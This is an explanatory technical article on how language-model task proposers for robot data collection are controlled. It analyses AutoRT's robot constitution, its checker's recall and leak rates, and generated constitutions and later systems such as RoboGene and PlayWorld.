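# Rules, quotas, deduplication and human review for robots that propose their own tasks

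## How a robot proposes its own tasks and what goes wrong

A task proposer is a language model, or a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text), that writes tasks for a robot to attempt based on a scene or a list of objects. Robotics researchers use task proposers to collect training data. Robots learn to handle objects largely from recordings of earlier attempts, which are expensive because each one needs a physical robot, a real scene and, traditionally, a person to decide what the robot should try. Having a model make that decision lets a small staff run many robots, including in rooms that nobody has set up for data collection.

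The arrangement has two recurrent faults. Without further guidance a task proposer tends to write the same easy tasks again and again. Developers can push it for variety, but then it tends to write more unsuitable tasks, meaning tasks that are unsafe or that the robot cannot do. Four practical controls bear on these faults:

- written rules, which form a robot constitution when they sit in a model's prompt as a list in ordinary language, together with a checker, a second model call that accepts or rejects tasks already on the list
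- quotas, which set a floor or a ceiling on how often a category, object, skill or task may come up; one way to apply them is least-frequently-used sampling, where the software chooses next the items it has used least so far
- removal of near-duplicate tasks
- human approval, either of every task or of a chosen fraction of them (sampled approval).

All four take operator time: the human minutes that go into designing, checking, supervising, resetting and correcting.

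### One cycle of AutoRT

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that ran the whole loop on a fleet of office robots, each with one arm, a wheeled base and a head-mounted camera. Each cycle begins with the robot driving to a destination that the software picks at random from a map of objects in the building. The software favors places whose objects resemble a short list of familiar names, such as apple, sponge and chip bag. The designers added this bias to get easier tasks, so some of the sameness in the data enters before any model has written a task.

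At the destination, a vision-language model describes the scene in writing from the camera image and names five objects in it. In one example, it lists soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. A separate language model then proposes tasks from this text alone. If the description includes an object that isn't there, the error carries over into the task list. Ahn and colleagues count such invented objects, along with motion blur, among the system's limitations.

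The language model's proposals also depended on the collect policy, the means of carrying out a task. AutoRT had three: a script that lowered the gripper onto a named object and lifted it; RT-2, a learned controller that turned images and an instruction into arm movements; and teleoperation, in which a person drove the arm remotely. The system drew one for each episode (one recorded attempt at one task by one robot), with odds that depended mainly on how many robots each person was supervising. The prompt then combined a role for the model, the robot constitution, the scene text and a passage specific to the chosen policy. For the script, the model was asked for three tasks of the form "pick" plus an object. For RT-2, it was asked for ten tasks from a menu of patterns such as moving one object near another, knocking something down or opening a drawer. For teleoperation, it was asked for ten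 tasks with complex, creative and dexterous motions and no "boring pick and place".

The checker then reviews the proposed tasks, a step Ahn and colleagues call affordance filtering. It is another language-model call, which receives the task list, the rules and a summary of what each collect policy can do. It either assigns each task to a policy that could carry it out or rejects the task and gives a reason. In their worked example, the system had randomly selected teleoperation at the start. The checker assigned two of the five proposals to teleoperation and two to RT-2, and it rejected the last because the task needed two arms. The system then chose at random between the two teleoperation tasks. After the robot attempts the task, the software scores how much the recording differs from earlier data. The cycle then starts again, occasionally after a person has tidied the scene.

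### What the deployment collected

Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings recorded about 77,000 episodes in this way, with a little over 20 running at once at the busiest times. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives 52 robots. The episodes cover more than 6,650 distinct instructions, with an average of 11 to 12 episodes each. Instructions count as distinct if their wording differs, so two phrasings of the same task count twice.

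| Collect policy | Episodes | Share of episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pick | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% |

These figures limit any claim about variety, because nearly 95% of the episodes came from a script that can only pick up objects. Teleoperation supplied 4% of the episodes but about 14% of the successful ones, based on the rates in the table, and it was the only policy that could be used for tasks outside a fixed set of patterns. RT-2 did badly because the buildings and objects differed so much from its training data, so the team ran it less often.

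### Repetition and unsuitable tasks

AutoRT's prompt can include an optional line of guidance from a human, such as "collect gardening tasks". Ahn and colleagues print some of the tasks the model proposed without it. For a table with plants, a bottle and a glass on it, the five tasks were to move the planter from one side of the table to the other, lift the glass and put it back, move the potted plant to another spot, lift the bottle and put it down elsewhere, and adjust the plant's position. A robot could do all five, but the last four would add very little to a dataset. In a cleaning scene, the model proposed moving a toy from the table to the desk and also from the desk to the table.

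The scene also limits the proposals. In an office, the cameras mostly show office supplies, so the model mostly writes office tasks. To counter this, the team gathered over 100 assorted objects, scattered some of them around the buildings and swapped them every day.

Prompting for variety works up to a point. On the project page, Ahn and colleagues show people carrying out proposals such as arranging cups in a circle and fluffing the pillows on a couch. But creative tasks are more likely to fall outside what a one-armed robot can safely do. The examples in the paper include cutting paper with scissors, lifting a table, moving a fire extinguisher, and opening a fridge while picking up a drink, which takes two hands. The first three come from a staged scene and from a prompt that the researchers wrote to produce unsafe tasks, so they show what a control has to catch but not how often such tasks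 come up. In a sample of 259 tasks from the normal prompts, with the rules in place, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 (12%) unsuitable. All the unsuitable tasks that the checker missed came from the teleoperation prompt. The team attributed this to that prompt's insistence on diversity.

One experiment measured the proposals before the checker removed any. The researchers put a robot in front of five scenes and compared three ways of generating tasks, with 75 tasks from each. The simplest was a template that joins a random verb to an object in view. The other two used AutoRT's language model, one without guidance and one with it. A task counted as feasible if it was possible, and as relevant if it followed the guidance.

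| Method | Feasible | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Verb-object template | 39 of 75 (52%) | 20 of 75 (27%) |
| AutoRT, unguided | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| AutoRT, guided | 58 of 75 (77%) | 46 of 75 (61%) |

The language model outperforms the template mostly because it rarely writes nonsensical phrases like "open keyboard", which random pairing produces. Guidance more than doubled relevance. It may also have reduced feasibility somewhat, as one would expect if more ambitious tasks are harder, but the gap is four tasks out of 75 and could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not measure repetition, so a task proposer that only ever suggested lifting a glass and putting it back would score 100% for feasibility.

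### Later systems

AutoRT's figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model might do better on any of them. The main later system is RoboGene (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It draws scenarios, objects and skills from fixed libraries by least-frequently-used sampling, then passes each draft task through three model-based critics and a human check. *RoboGene* compares 900 of the system's tasks with 900 each from a rule-based program, human designers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

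Their results for the two general-purpose models suggest that models newer than AutoRT's still repeat themselves. Both models had the full library of 1,137 objects in their prompts, but GPT-4o used only 353 of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 247. GPT-4o also set nearly 90% of its tasks in homes, kitchens and offices, although the list had eight kinds of setting. Both models also proposed impossible tasks, with objects that the laboratory did not have. These made up 62 of the 415 object types in GPT-4o's tasks and 268 of the 515 in Gemini's. The human designers repeated themselves too. They could read every earlier task, yet they soon fell back on small changes such as swapping one object for another, and picking and placing made up over 40% of the skills in their set.

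Other recent systems keep AutoRT's loop but change how tasks are proposed. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a real robot arm unattended for up to eight hours at a time. Their vision-language model writes one short instruction per episode directly from the camera image, and is prompted to vary the verbs and nouns because the learned controller often moves differently when the wording changes slightly. Two instructions with nearly the same meaning can therefore produce different data, which complicates the case for deleting near-duplicates. For protection, the team relied on limits to the arm's motion and a standing instruction to return straying objects to the middle of the table.

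Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, worked mostly in simulation and used a formula to choose tasks. A language model writes a pool of candidates, and the software multiplies each one's novelty score by its difficulty score and selects the task with the highest result. The novelty score is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the task's object-skill pairs, where n is how many times the robot has already tried that pair. An untried pair scores 1, and a pair with eight past attempts scores 1/3. The difficulty score is 4r(1 − r), where r is the average estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. It is 1 at a 50% success rate, 0.36 at 90%, and 0 at either 0% or 100%. The formula penalises trivial and impossible tasks but has no term for danger, so a task with a knife would get the top score if its object-skill pairs were untried and its estimated success rate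 was 50%.

### Measures

Published studies of these controls use different measures, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a task proposer writes 100 tasks, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 are unsuitable. A checker rejects 8 of the acceptable tasks and 15 of the unsuitable ones. The 77 tasks that pass include 5 unsuitable ones.

Recall is the share of unsuitable tasks that a checker or human reviewer rejects (here 15 of 20, or 75%). The leak rate is the share of accepted tasks that should have been rejected (5 of 77, or 6.5%). The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable tasks that the checker rejects (8 of 80, or 10%).

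The leak rate depends on the tasks the proposer sends as well as on the checker's recall. If a push for variety raises the number of unsuitable tasks from 20 to 40 and the checker still has 75% recall, it rejects 30 of them and lets 10 through, along with 54 acceptable tasks. The leak rate then rises to 15.6%, or 10 of the 64 accepted tasks.

Coverage is the share of a fixed list of objects or skills that appears at least once in the proposed tasks. If a laboratory owns 50 objects and 100 proposed tasks mention 20 of them, object coverage is 40%. An object mentioned once counts as much as one mentioned thirty times, so coverage shows how much of the list a task proposer has left out but is a poor measure of how evenly it uses the rest.

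Coverage also cannot detect when two tasks differ only in wording, so researchers use embeddings for this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that similar items lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, so "put the cup on the shelf" and "place the mug on the shelf" should score near 1.

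## Writing the rules a task proposer must follow

Written rules act earlier than the other controls because they are in the prompt when the model starts to propose tasks. Ahn and colleagues print AutoRT's full robot constitution, which has nine rules in four groups. The foundational rules (F1 to F3) adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The safety rules (S1 to S3) list things the robot should leave alone, the embodiment rules (E1 and E2) describe what its body cannot do, and the guidance rule (G1) states a request from the operator.

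| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| F1 | The robot may not injure a human being |
| F2 | The robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with F1 |
| F3 | The robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with F1 or F2 |
| S1 | No tasks involving humans, animals or living things |
| S2 | No interaction with sharp objects, such as a knife |
| S3 | No interaction with electrical objects, such as a computer or tablet |
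| E1 | No lifting of objects heavier than a book; the robot cannot move a couch but can push plastic chairs |
| E2 | No tasks that need two arms, such as opening a bottle |
| G1 | The robot should follow the human command, if there is one |

### The foundational rules

Under Asimov's first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm. F1 omits the clause about inaction. Ahn and colleagues explain that their robots have limited agency and that they did not want to bias them towards inaction. An arm on wheels can do little to prevent most accidents, and a model following the clause might propose rescues that the robot could not carry out. The reason about bias is less clear, since the clause forbids a kind of inaction. Perhaps they worried that a model required to consider every preventable harm would become too cautious to propose many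 tasks, but they do not explain this.

Asimov put obedience second and self-preservation third, so his robots had to carry out an order even if it would destroy them. AutoRT swaps the two because, according to Ahn and colleagues, its robots currently need more protection from people who ask for dangerous tasks than people need from the robots. If an operator asks for tasks around a full sink, for example, F2, the self-preservation rule, gives the model a reason not to propose putting the gripper under water.

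The foundational rules don't name specific objects or actions, so the model has to infer what would injure someone or endanger the robot.

### The safety, embodiment and guidance rules

Read literally, S1 keeps the robot away from potted plants as well as people and animals, because plants are living things. Yet the checker's prompt in AutoRT includes a worked example that accepts watering plants, and when the researchers asked for gardening tasks, the language model proposed removing dead leaves from a plant. The developers probably wanted to allow such tasks, but the rule makes no exception for plants, so another model could reasonably refuse every gardening task.

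S2 and S3 are blunter and make no exception for harmless contact, such as pushing a closed laptop aside. None of the three safety rules mentions fragility, although Ahn and colleagues describe them as discouraging the robot from handling fragile objects. One proposal in the paper was to lift a glass from a table and place it in a dishwasher. Under the safety rules, a model could reject this task only because the dishwasher is an electrical object.

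E1 sets the weight limit by comparison with a book, which suits a language model that works from a written description and cannot weigh objects. The limit applies only to lifting. In one test, the checker rejected tasks that involved picking up a fire extinguisher but accepted rotating one to check its label. Both decisions fit the wording of E1, whether or not the developers wanted a robot to handle fire extinguishers at all.

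Whether a task satisfies E2 can depend on a detail that the scene description leaves out. Another of the gardening proposals was to pour water from a bottle into a planter. The robot can do this with one hand if the bottle is open but would need two if the cap is on.

G1 holds the operator's request, or "N/A" if there is none. The constitution is unclear about what happens when a request conflicts with a safety rule. F3 requires the robot to obey orders unless they conflict with F1 or F2, so, read literally, it places an operator's order above the ban on electrical objects. But the prompt also contains a promise not to propose any task that violates the rules, which suggests that the ban takes priority.

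When the researchers asked how the robot would clean up a mess, the model proposed unplugging a cable from the electronics on a desk and coiling it neatly, which breaks S3. One example isn't enough to show that the gap in F3 caused this, but a developer could easily close the gap by adding the safety and embodiment rules to F3's list of exceptions.

### Where the rules enter the prompt

AutoRT's prompts are written in the first person, from the robot's point of view. The first line describes a robot operating in an office. The next line calls the robot ethical and law-abiding and lists the rules, starting with the foundational ones and ending with guidance, followed by a promise not to violate them. The next part changes with each scene. It includes descriptions of the room and a list of objects, or only the objects if the scripted pick is to carry out the task. The software then adds a suffix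 for the chosen collect policy. The prompt ends with the number 1, so the model continues by writing the first item of a list.

The prompts for all three collect policies contain the same nine rules and differ only in the suffix and a few words of the introduction. A proposer that keeps to the scripted pick's fixed format can hardly express a two-handed task, so E2 is rarely needed for that policy.

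The suffix for RT-2 includes some common-sense guidance along with its list of patterns. According to this guidance, drawers and cabinets can open but an apple cannot, and moving an apple from the counter to a bowl is reasonable only if the apple is on the counter and the scene contains a bowl.

The teleoperation suffix has no fixed patterns. It bans "boring pick and place" and moving objects near each other, and gives inserting a key into a lock as an example of the precise, useful motion that tasks should involve. Because it sets so few limits on form, this prompt relies most on the constitution.

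Besides the rules and the collect policies, the checker's prompt contains 14 worked examples, of which nine are acceptances and five are rejections. Two rejections cite E1 (a water-cooler jug and a door, both too heavy), one cites E2 (peeling a banana), and one cites F1 (picking up a person). The fifth rejects picking up a shadow, which is not a real object, and cites no rule. None cites a safety rule. One acceptance, putting beans into a coffee grinder, is hard to reconcile with S3 if the grinder is electric. Language models often follow the examples in a prompt closely, so a developer who edits the rules should also check that the examples still agree with them.

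### Preventing harm, stating limits and asking for variety

The instructions in these prompts serve different purposes. F1 and the safety rules prevent harm, and F2 prevents harm to the robot itself. E1 and E2 state the robot's physical limits. The ban on boring pick and place tasks is meant to increase variety, and AutoRT puts it in the suffix, outside the constitution. The remaining rules, F3 and G1, determine how far an operator can direct the robot.

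Keeping these jobs apart helps because their failures have different consequences. If the model breaks a harm rule, someone could get hurt. Breaking a limit usually wastes an attempt, and failing to provide variety produces one more dull episode. The rules also go out of date at different times. A laboratory that buys a two-armed robot should delete E2 at once, but it still needs the rule about knives.

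Demands for variety are the hardest of the three to put into a rule. The task and the scene are enough to judge whether a task needs two arms, but whether it is boring depends on what the dataset already contains. AutoRT's prompt includes no record of earlier tasks, so the model can avoid the words "pick" and "place" but can't check whether the fleet wiped the same table yesterday.

The model often failed to follow even the simple version of the demand. Ahn and colleagues print 20 example tasks from the teleoperation prompt, and 17 of them only involve picking something up, putting it somewhere or moving it. The suffix forbids such tasks, which include picking up a banana, picking up a stapler and moving an orange near some paper. The examples are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them to compare two vision-language models. But the checker would not have removed such tasks,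 since its prompt does not require variety and one of its worked examples accepts the orange task.

### What a ban removes and what a vague rule leaves open

A ban on a category of tasks keeps it out of the data for as long as the ban stands. S2 excludes putting scissors away in a drawer as well as cutting paper with them. On a strict reading, S3 covers coffee machines, microwaves and light switches as well as computers, which together are a good part of what people touch in an office. E2 excludes opening bottles and jars. A quota cannot bring these tasks back, because the checker applies the same bans to tasks proposed to fill it. AutoRT's team also cleared the rooms of objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle, so the cameras had fewer chances to record them.

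Other parts of the system can work against the rules. AutoRT chooses destinations using a list of familiar names that includes a microwave oven, a coffee machine, a socket and a human, all of which S1 or S3 puts off limits. The software averages the whole list, so the word "socket" does not send a robot straight to a socket, but some trips are still likely to end in front of objects that the robot may not touch.

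Whether the lost data matters depends on the rule's purpose. E2 excludes almost no useful data, because a one-armed robot has little use for recordings of two-handed tasks that it cannot perform. The loss matters more with S2 and S3. Ahn and colleagues based the safety rules on the robots' capabilities at the time, but a robot that never records a task with a sharp object also never collects the data that might improve its capabilities.

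One option is to make the ban depend on the collect policy, so that a trained person driving the arm may touch scissors but the learned controller may not. AutoRT's constitution doesn't make this distinction, although its prompts already change with the policy and could easily include it.

A vague rule excludes less but leaves the decision to the model. F1 does not settle whether the robot may carry a cup of hot coffee past someone's chair. One model might accept the task and another reject it, or the same model might change its answer when the task is reworded. Vague rules are also harder to audit. If a checker rejects a task under E2, an operator can see whether the task really needs two arms, but if it rejects one under F1, the operator has to guess which possible injury was the reason. F1 does cover dangers nobody thought to list, so it makes sense to keep a general rule as a backup to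 the specific ones, as AutoRT does, as long as nobody relies on it for a known hazard.

### Generating a constitution from data

AutoRT's developers wrote their rules by hand, so the list reflects the hazards they thought of. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a framework that generates rules automatically from real-world data. Semantic safety concerns what objects and actions mean in a situation, rather than whether the arm will hit something. For example, a robot could cause a fire by placing a plastic bowl on a hot stove, even if it moves smoothly.

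The source material is real visual scenes and hospital reports of human injuries, which text- and image-generation models turn into situations that a robot should avoid. The injury reports are useful because they record accidents that a developer might not think of. In an invented example, a toddler pulls a tablecloth and scalds herself with tea. A rule writer could derive a narrow rule from this (do not put hot drinks on a tablecloth when a small child is present) or a broad one (keep hot liquids out of children's reach). The broad rule applies to many more scenes than the narrow one but takes more judgement to apply. The researchers explored this trade-off with constitutions of different lengths.

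The generated constitutions then go into a model's prompt, much as AutoRT's does, and the model judges behavior against them. Both systems borrow from Constitutional AI, in which a language model critiques output using a written list of principles. The researchers measured the alignment rate, the share of judgements that matched human preferences about which behavior is desirable and safe. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%. Generated constitutions outperformed both human-written ones and prompts with no constitution.

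The framework also includes a process called auto-amending, which revises the rules automatically to add nuance. The researchers claim only that amendments can increase alignment with human preferences. A model can also make a rule worse by rewriting it, since an exception that fixes one case may also apply to cases where it shouldn't. People can read and edit a generated constitution, so a developer has a chance to catch such mistakes before a robot uses it.

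### A worked amendment

To amend a rule, a person or model looks for a case where the rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and tests the new wording on other cases. The following invented example starts with AutoRT's rule S2.

The draft rule forbids any interaction with sharp objects. A reviewer looks for harmless tasks that the rule blocks and finds that it would stop the robot from moving a kitchen knife in a plastic sheath from a desk to a drawer. The reviewer adds an exception for sharp objects whose whole blade is covered.

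Testing the new wording reveals two problems. The task "pull the knife out of its sheath" now passes, because the blade is covered when the task begins. And if the scene description mentions only "a knife", the rule doesn't specify whether the model should treat the blade as covered. The reviewer amends the rule again to require that the cover stay on throughout the task and that the model treat a blade as bare unless the description mentions a cover.

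| Proposed task | Draft rule | First amendment | Second amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sheathed knife in the drawer | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Put the bare knife in the drawer | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Pull the knife out of its sheath | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Put the knife in the drawer (no mention of a cover) | Reject | Model guesses | Reject |

The final rule allows one useful kind of task and still forbids all cutting, but it makes the robot's safety depend on the scene description. If the vision-language model reports a sheath that isn't there, a task with a bare knife can pass. The draft rule would have blocked that task. The amendment therefore lowers the false rejection rate but may raise the leak rate. A laboratory with unreliable scene descriptions might do better to keep the draft rule and accept the loss of data.

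Developers should also test each amendment on cases that the old rule handled correctly. In this example, a reviewer who tested only the sheathed knife would have stopped after the first amendment.

### What the ASIMOV score measures

The alignment rates come from the ASIMOV Benchmark, which the 2025 paper introduced together with the framework. The benchmark's datasets contain about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, and they test whether a model agrees with people about what a robot should or should not do. An alignment rate of 84.3% does not mean that 15.7% of the tasks a checker accepts are unsuitable, for three reasons.

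- An alignment rate counts disagreements in both directions. Suppose a test has 500 acceptable and 500 undesirable actions, and two checkers each make 157 mistakes. If all of one checker's mistakes are undesirable actions that it accepts, its leak rate is 157 of 657, or 24%. If all of the other's mistakes are acceptable actions that it rejects, its leak rate is zero. Both have an alignment rate of 84.3%.
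- The mix of tasks is different. The benchmark's designers set out to generate undesirable situations, while a task proposer with rules in its prompt mostly writes acceptable tasks. In AutoRT's sample of normal proposals, 12% were unsuitable. With that mix, the leak rate of the more lenient checker would fall from 24% to about 4%, even though its judgement had not changed.
- Some unsuitable tasks are not dangerous. A robot with one arm cannot peel a banana, but there is nothing undesirable about trying. A constitution could score well on questions of safety and still let through many tasks that the robot cannot do.

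The score is still useful for comparing constitutions on the same questions. To estimate a leak rate, a laboratory would have to run its own proposals through the checker and have people label the results.

### Generated rules and enforcement in 2026

Other researchers have begun to use generated constitutions in their prompts. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of robot planners that use vision-language models, gives its planner 63 numbered rules that match the wording of one of the constitutions from the 2025 paper. Before the rules, the prompt separately lists the robot's capabilities: a mobile base, one arm with a gripper, and a maximum payload of 100 kg. AutoRT's robots, by contrast, could lift nothing heavier than a book. The same constitution can serve both kinds of robot because its safety rules don't include the robot's physical limits.

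Many of the hazard rules are broad, however. For example, the robot must prioritize safety around humans and flammable materials, seek expert advice about unfamiliar substances, and report hazards to the appropriate authorities. These principles are sensible for a robot that works among people, but they give a task proposer little help. If there is a cigarette lighter on a desk, the instruction to prioritize safety does not settle whether "put the lighter in the drawer" belongs on the list. S2 and S3 may be crude, but they would give the same answer more often.

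More rules would not solve this completely, because a written list can cover only so many cases. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) similarly argues that no training pipeline can cover every situation a robot may meet, and that ideas of safety must become more nuanced as robots become more capable.

Better wording also cannot guarantee that a model will obey. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. Some recent systems therefore enforce part of their safety requirements in ordinary software. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system in which fixed checks run outside the model, so the model cannot bypass them. Before the robot's base moves, the software takes a fresh reading of the space around it. It blocks navigation if no immediate direction is clear, and it shortens direct movements to the distance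 available. These checks protect against collisions whatever the model proposes, but they do not judge whether a task is sensible. The paper lists force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

*LabGuard* (2026) turns written rules into checks that run while a robot works in a laboratory. This method suits some of AutoRT's rules better than others. A developer could replace E1's comparison to a book with a weight limit and look up each object's weight in an inventory. S2 would need a list of sharp objects, and the check would miss any sharp object not on it. F1 has no obvious equivalent check, because software would first need a definition of every way a task might injure someone. A rule like that has to stay in the prompt, where its effect depends on how the task proposer and the checker interpret it.

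## Checking proposed tasks against the rules

AutoRT's checker reviews proposed tasks because the task proposer may break the rules in its prompt. Ahn and colleagues describe this step as a form of self-reflection, in which a model criticizes its own output. The review can catch slips, but it is less likely to make up for missing knowledge, because a model that doesn't recognize a hazard when it writes a task may not recognize it when it checks the task either.

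### How the checker decides

The checker's prompt first describes a robot that works in an office and tries to perform as many useful tasks as possible. It then gives the constitution, a short summary of each collect policy (for teleoperation, only that it "asks a human for help") and the option to reject a task. The 14 worked examples follow, and then the new tasks. The checker outputs one line per task, with either a policy or a reason to reject the task.

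The worked examples also lead the checker to restate tasks. "Grab the teddy bear" becomes "pick teddy bear", which fits the script's fixed format, and "pour the kettle you are holding into the plant" becomes "water the plants". Restating a task can change its meaning. In a test without the constitution, the checker changed "pick up the scissors and simulate a cutting action" to "pick scissors and knock" and assigned it to RT-2. A laboratory should keep both versions, because reviewers who see only the original proposals would miss such changes.

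The checker's reasons for rejecting tasks help operators maintain the rules. For a proposal to arrange a pair of scissors and a fire extinguisher neatly on a table, the checker cited S2 for the scissors and E1 for the extinguisher. An operator can count these citations to see which rule rules out the most tasks. The reasons are generated text, though, and a model can cite a plausible rule for a decision that had another cause.

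The system has already drawn a collect policy by this point, so a yes-or-no answer for that policy would be enough. Ahn and colleagues instead had the checker sort tasks among all three policies and found that this worked fine. The software then picks at random from the tasks assigned to the drawn policy, regardless of how useful or doubtful each one is. If eight tasks pass and one is unsuitable, the software has a one in eight chance of picking it. The leak rate is therefore the most direct measure of what reaches a robot or a teleoperator.

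### Results in ordinary scenes

Ahn and colleagues compared their labels for 259 ordinary proposals from 64 scenes with the checker's decisions. The checker rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable proposals and 28 of the 228 acceptable ones. Of the 214 proposals it accepted, 200 were acceptable.

| Researchers' label | Checker accepted | Checker rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
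| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

Recall is 17 of 31, or 55%. The leak rate is 14 of 214, or 6.5%, and the false rejection rate is 28 of 228, or 12%.

Before the check, 12% of the tasks were unsuitable, and the checker cut that share by almost half. Of its 45 rejections, 17 were correct, whereas 45 random rejections would have caught only five or six unsuitable tasks. The other 28 (62%) were mistakes. Ahn and colleagues consider it better to reject too many tasks than too few, which is reasonable when the model can easily write another list. The counts don't show whether the checker kept rejecting the same kind of task, which would matter more because that kind would then be missing from the dataset.

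The recall figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 31 tasks. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 71%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger, since several tasks came from each scene and could share errors. To estimate recall to within ten percentage points, a laboratory would need nearly 100 unsuitable tasks. If 12% of proposals are unsuitable, it would have to label about 800 proposals to find that many.

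The researchers used a single label for "safe and feasible", so the 14 leaks may include both harmless tasks that need two hands and tasks that could injure someone. A laboratory that repeats this measurement should label safety and feasibility separately.

### Why the misses came from teleoperation

Ahn and colleagues blame the 14 misses, all from the teleoperation prompt, on the pressure for diversity. That pressure could cause misses by leading the model to propose more unsuitable tasks, by making those tasks harder for the checker to recognize, or both.

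The checker's prompt gives some support to the second explanation. It lists the motions that the scripted pick and RT-2 can perform, so the checker can reject anything else for those policies. Its description of teleoperation sets no limits, so there the checker has only the constitution and the worked examples to go on. Most of the rejections in those examples are obvious, such as picking up a door, and are little help in judging a creative task that nobody anticipated.

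The published counts are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because they leave out how many unsuitable tasks each prompt produced. They don't prove that the demand for diversity was responsible either, because the teleoperation prompt also lacks a fixed format, which could make its tasks riskier even without that demand. A laboratory could test the demand's effect by running the prompt on the same scenes with and without the sentence that bans boring tasks.

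Whatever the cause, the overall leak rate of 6.5% understates the rate for teleoperation and overstates it for the other two policies, which had no leaks in this sample. Teleoperation's leak rate was 13% if its prompt produced half of the 214 accepted tasks, and 26% if it produced a quarter. The sample averaged about four tasks per scene, which suggests that many of the lists were for the scripted pick, since its prompt asks for three tasks and the others ask for ten.

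The robots carried out none of the 14 tasks because the teleoperators rejected them. The leaks occurred under the one collect policy where a person reads the task before the arm moves. A system that gave creative tasks to a learned controller would lose this protection unless it added a separate human review. The concern is realistic because the controller in *PlayWorld* already runs unattended on free-form instructions.

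### Results in hazardous scenes

The researchers also tested the constitution in five scenes that they had filled with things a robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They generated about 50 tasks with each of three teleoperation prompts: the normal prompt with the constitution, the same prompt without it, and a third prompt, also without the constitution, that they wrote to produce unsafe tasks.

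They then compared three settings: no checker, a checker without the constitution, and a checker with it. In the table, "safe" means both safe and feasible. The last column is calculated from the other counts.

| Proposer's prompt | Checker | Safe tasks among those left | Recall | Safe tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to be unsafe | None | 13 of 49 (27%) | – | – |
| Written to be unsafe | Without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 2 of 13 |
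| Written to be unsafe | With rules | 13 of 15 (87%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 13 |
| Without rules | None | 9 of 50 (18%) | – | – |
| Without rules | Without rules | 5 of 34 (15%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 4 of 9 |
| Without rules | With rules | 8 of 14 (57%) | 35 of 41 (85%) | 1 of 9 |
| With rules | None | 35 of 50 (70%) | – | – |
| With rules | Without rules | 26 of 39 (67%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 9 of 35 |
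| With rules | With rules | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 35 |

The last row of the table gives recall as 10/15, but the paper prints 26/39. The printed fraction cannot be right because that prompt produced only 15 unsafe tasks. Five of them were among the 30 accepted tasks, so the checker must have rejected the other 10. Both fractions equal 67%, so the printed percentage is correct. The row above also gives 26/39 as the share of safe tasks, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

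Adding the rules to the proposer's prompt raised the number of safe proposals from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50. The two prompts differed only in the rules, and the gap in these scenes is too large to be due to chance. But the test used only five staged scenes, so the effect may differ in other rooms.

The rules made an equally large difference to the checker. Without rules, it rejected 18 of the 92 unsafe tasks (20%) and 15 of the 57 safe ones (26%) across the three sets of proposals, so it was slightly more likely to reject a safe task than an unsafe one. With the rules, it rejected 79 unsafe tasks (86%) and 11 safe ones (19%).

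The checker without rules still had the worked examples, including rejections that cited rules by number. From these it could learn to reject tasks that involved objects that were too heavy or that needed two arms, but none of the examples concerned sharp objects. It accepted several tasks that involved cutting with scissors, and the full checker rejected all of them under S2.

Using the rules in both the proposer's prompt and the checker left 30 tasks, of which 25 were safe. Compared with using the rules only in the prompt, adding the checker removed 10 unsafe tasks and 10 safe ones, which reduced the share of unsafe tasks from 30% to 17%. Losing the safe tasks is worthwhile if a robot would otherwise attempt the tasks unattended, but 17% would still be far too high in a room with people and knives.

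Ahn and colleagues conclude that including the rules at both steps gives the best results. That combination did leave the most safe tasks after the full checker (25, compared with 13 and 8). But the share of safe tasks was highest, at 87%, when the full checker followed the prompt written to be unsafe. That figure is based on only 15 tasks, and labelling one of the safe tasks unsafe would have brought it below 83%.

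The full checker's recall fell as the proposals improved, from 94% with the unsafe prompt to 85% without rules and 67% with them. In ordinary scenes it was 55%. This is probably because rules in the proposer's prompt prevent the most obvious violations, so the remaining unsafe tasks are harder to recognize. The samples are too small to establish a trend, since the 67% comes from 15 tasks and has a confidence interval from about 42% to 85%. Still, developers should not expect recall in normal operation to match recall on a test full of blatant hazards.

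### Critics that repair tasks

AutoRT's checker can restate a task but has no step for fixing a faulty one. RoboGene tries to repair its drafts through a process also called self-reflection. Three critics, each a language-model call with its own prompt, read every draft and return a yes or no with a short analysis.

- The plausibility critic compares the task with the robot's body, the properties of the objects and the order of the steps. One of its worked examples rejects unscrewing a bottle cap with one arm because nothing holds the bottle still, and suggests adding a fixture or using two arms.
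- The constraint critic checks that the task uses only objects and skills from the supplied lists. Names have to match exactly. In one example, it rejects "wooden board" and suggests "blackboard", which is on the list.
- The novelty critic looks for overuse of common skills, such as yet another pick and place.

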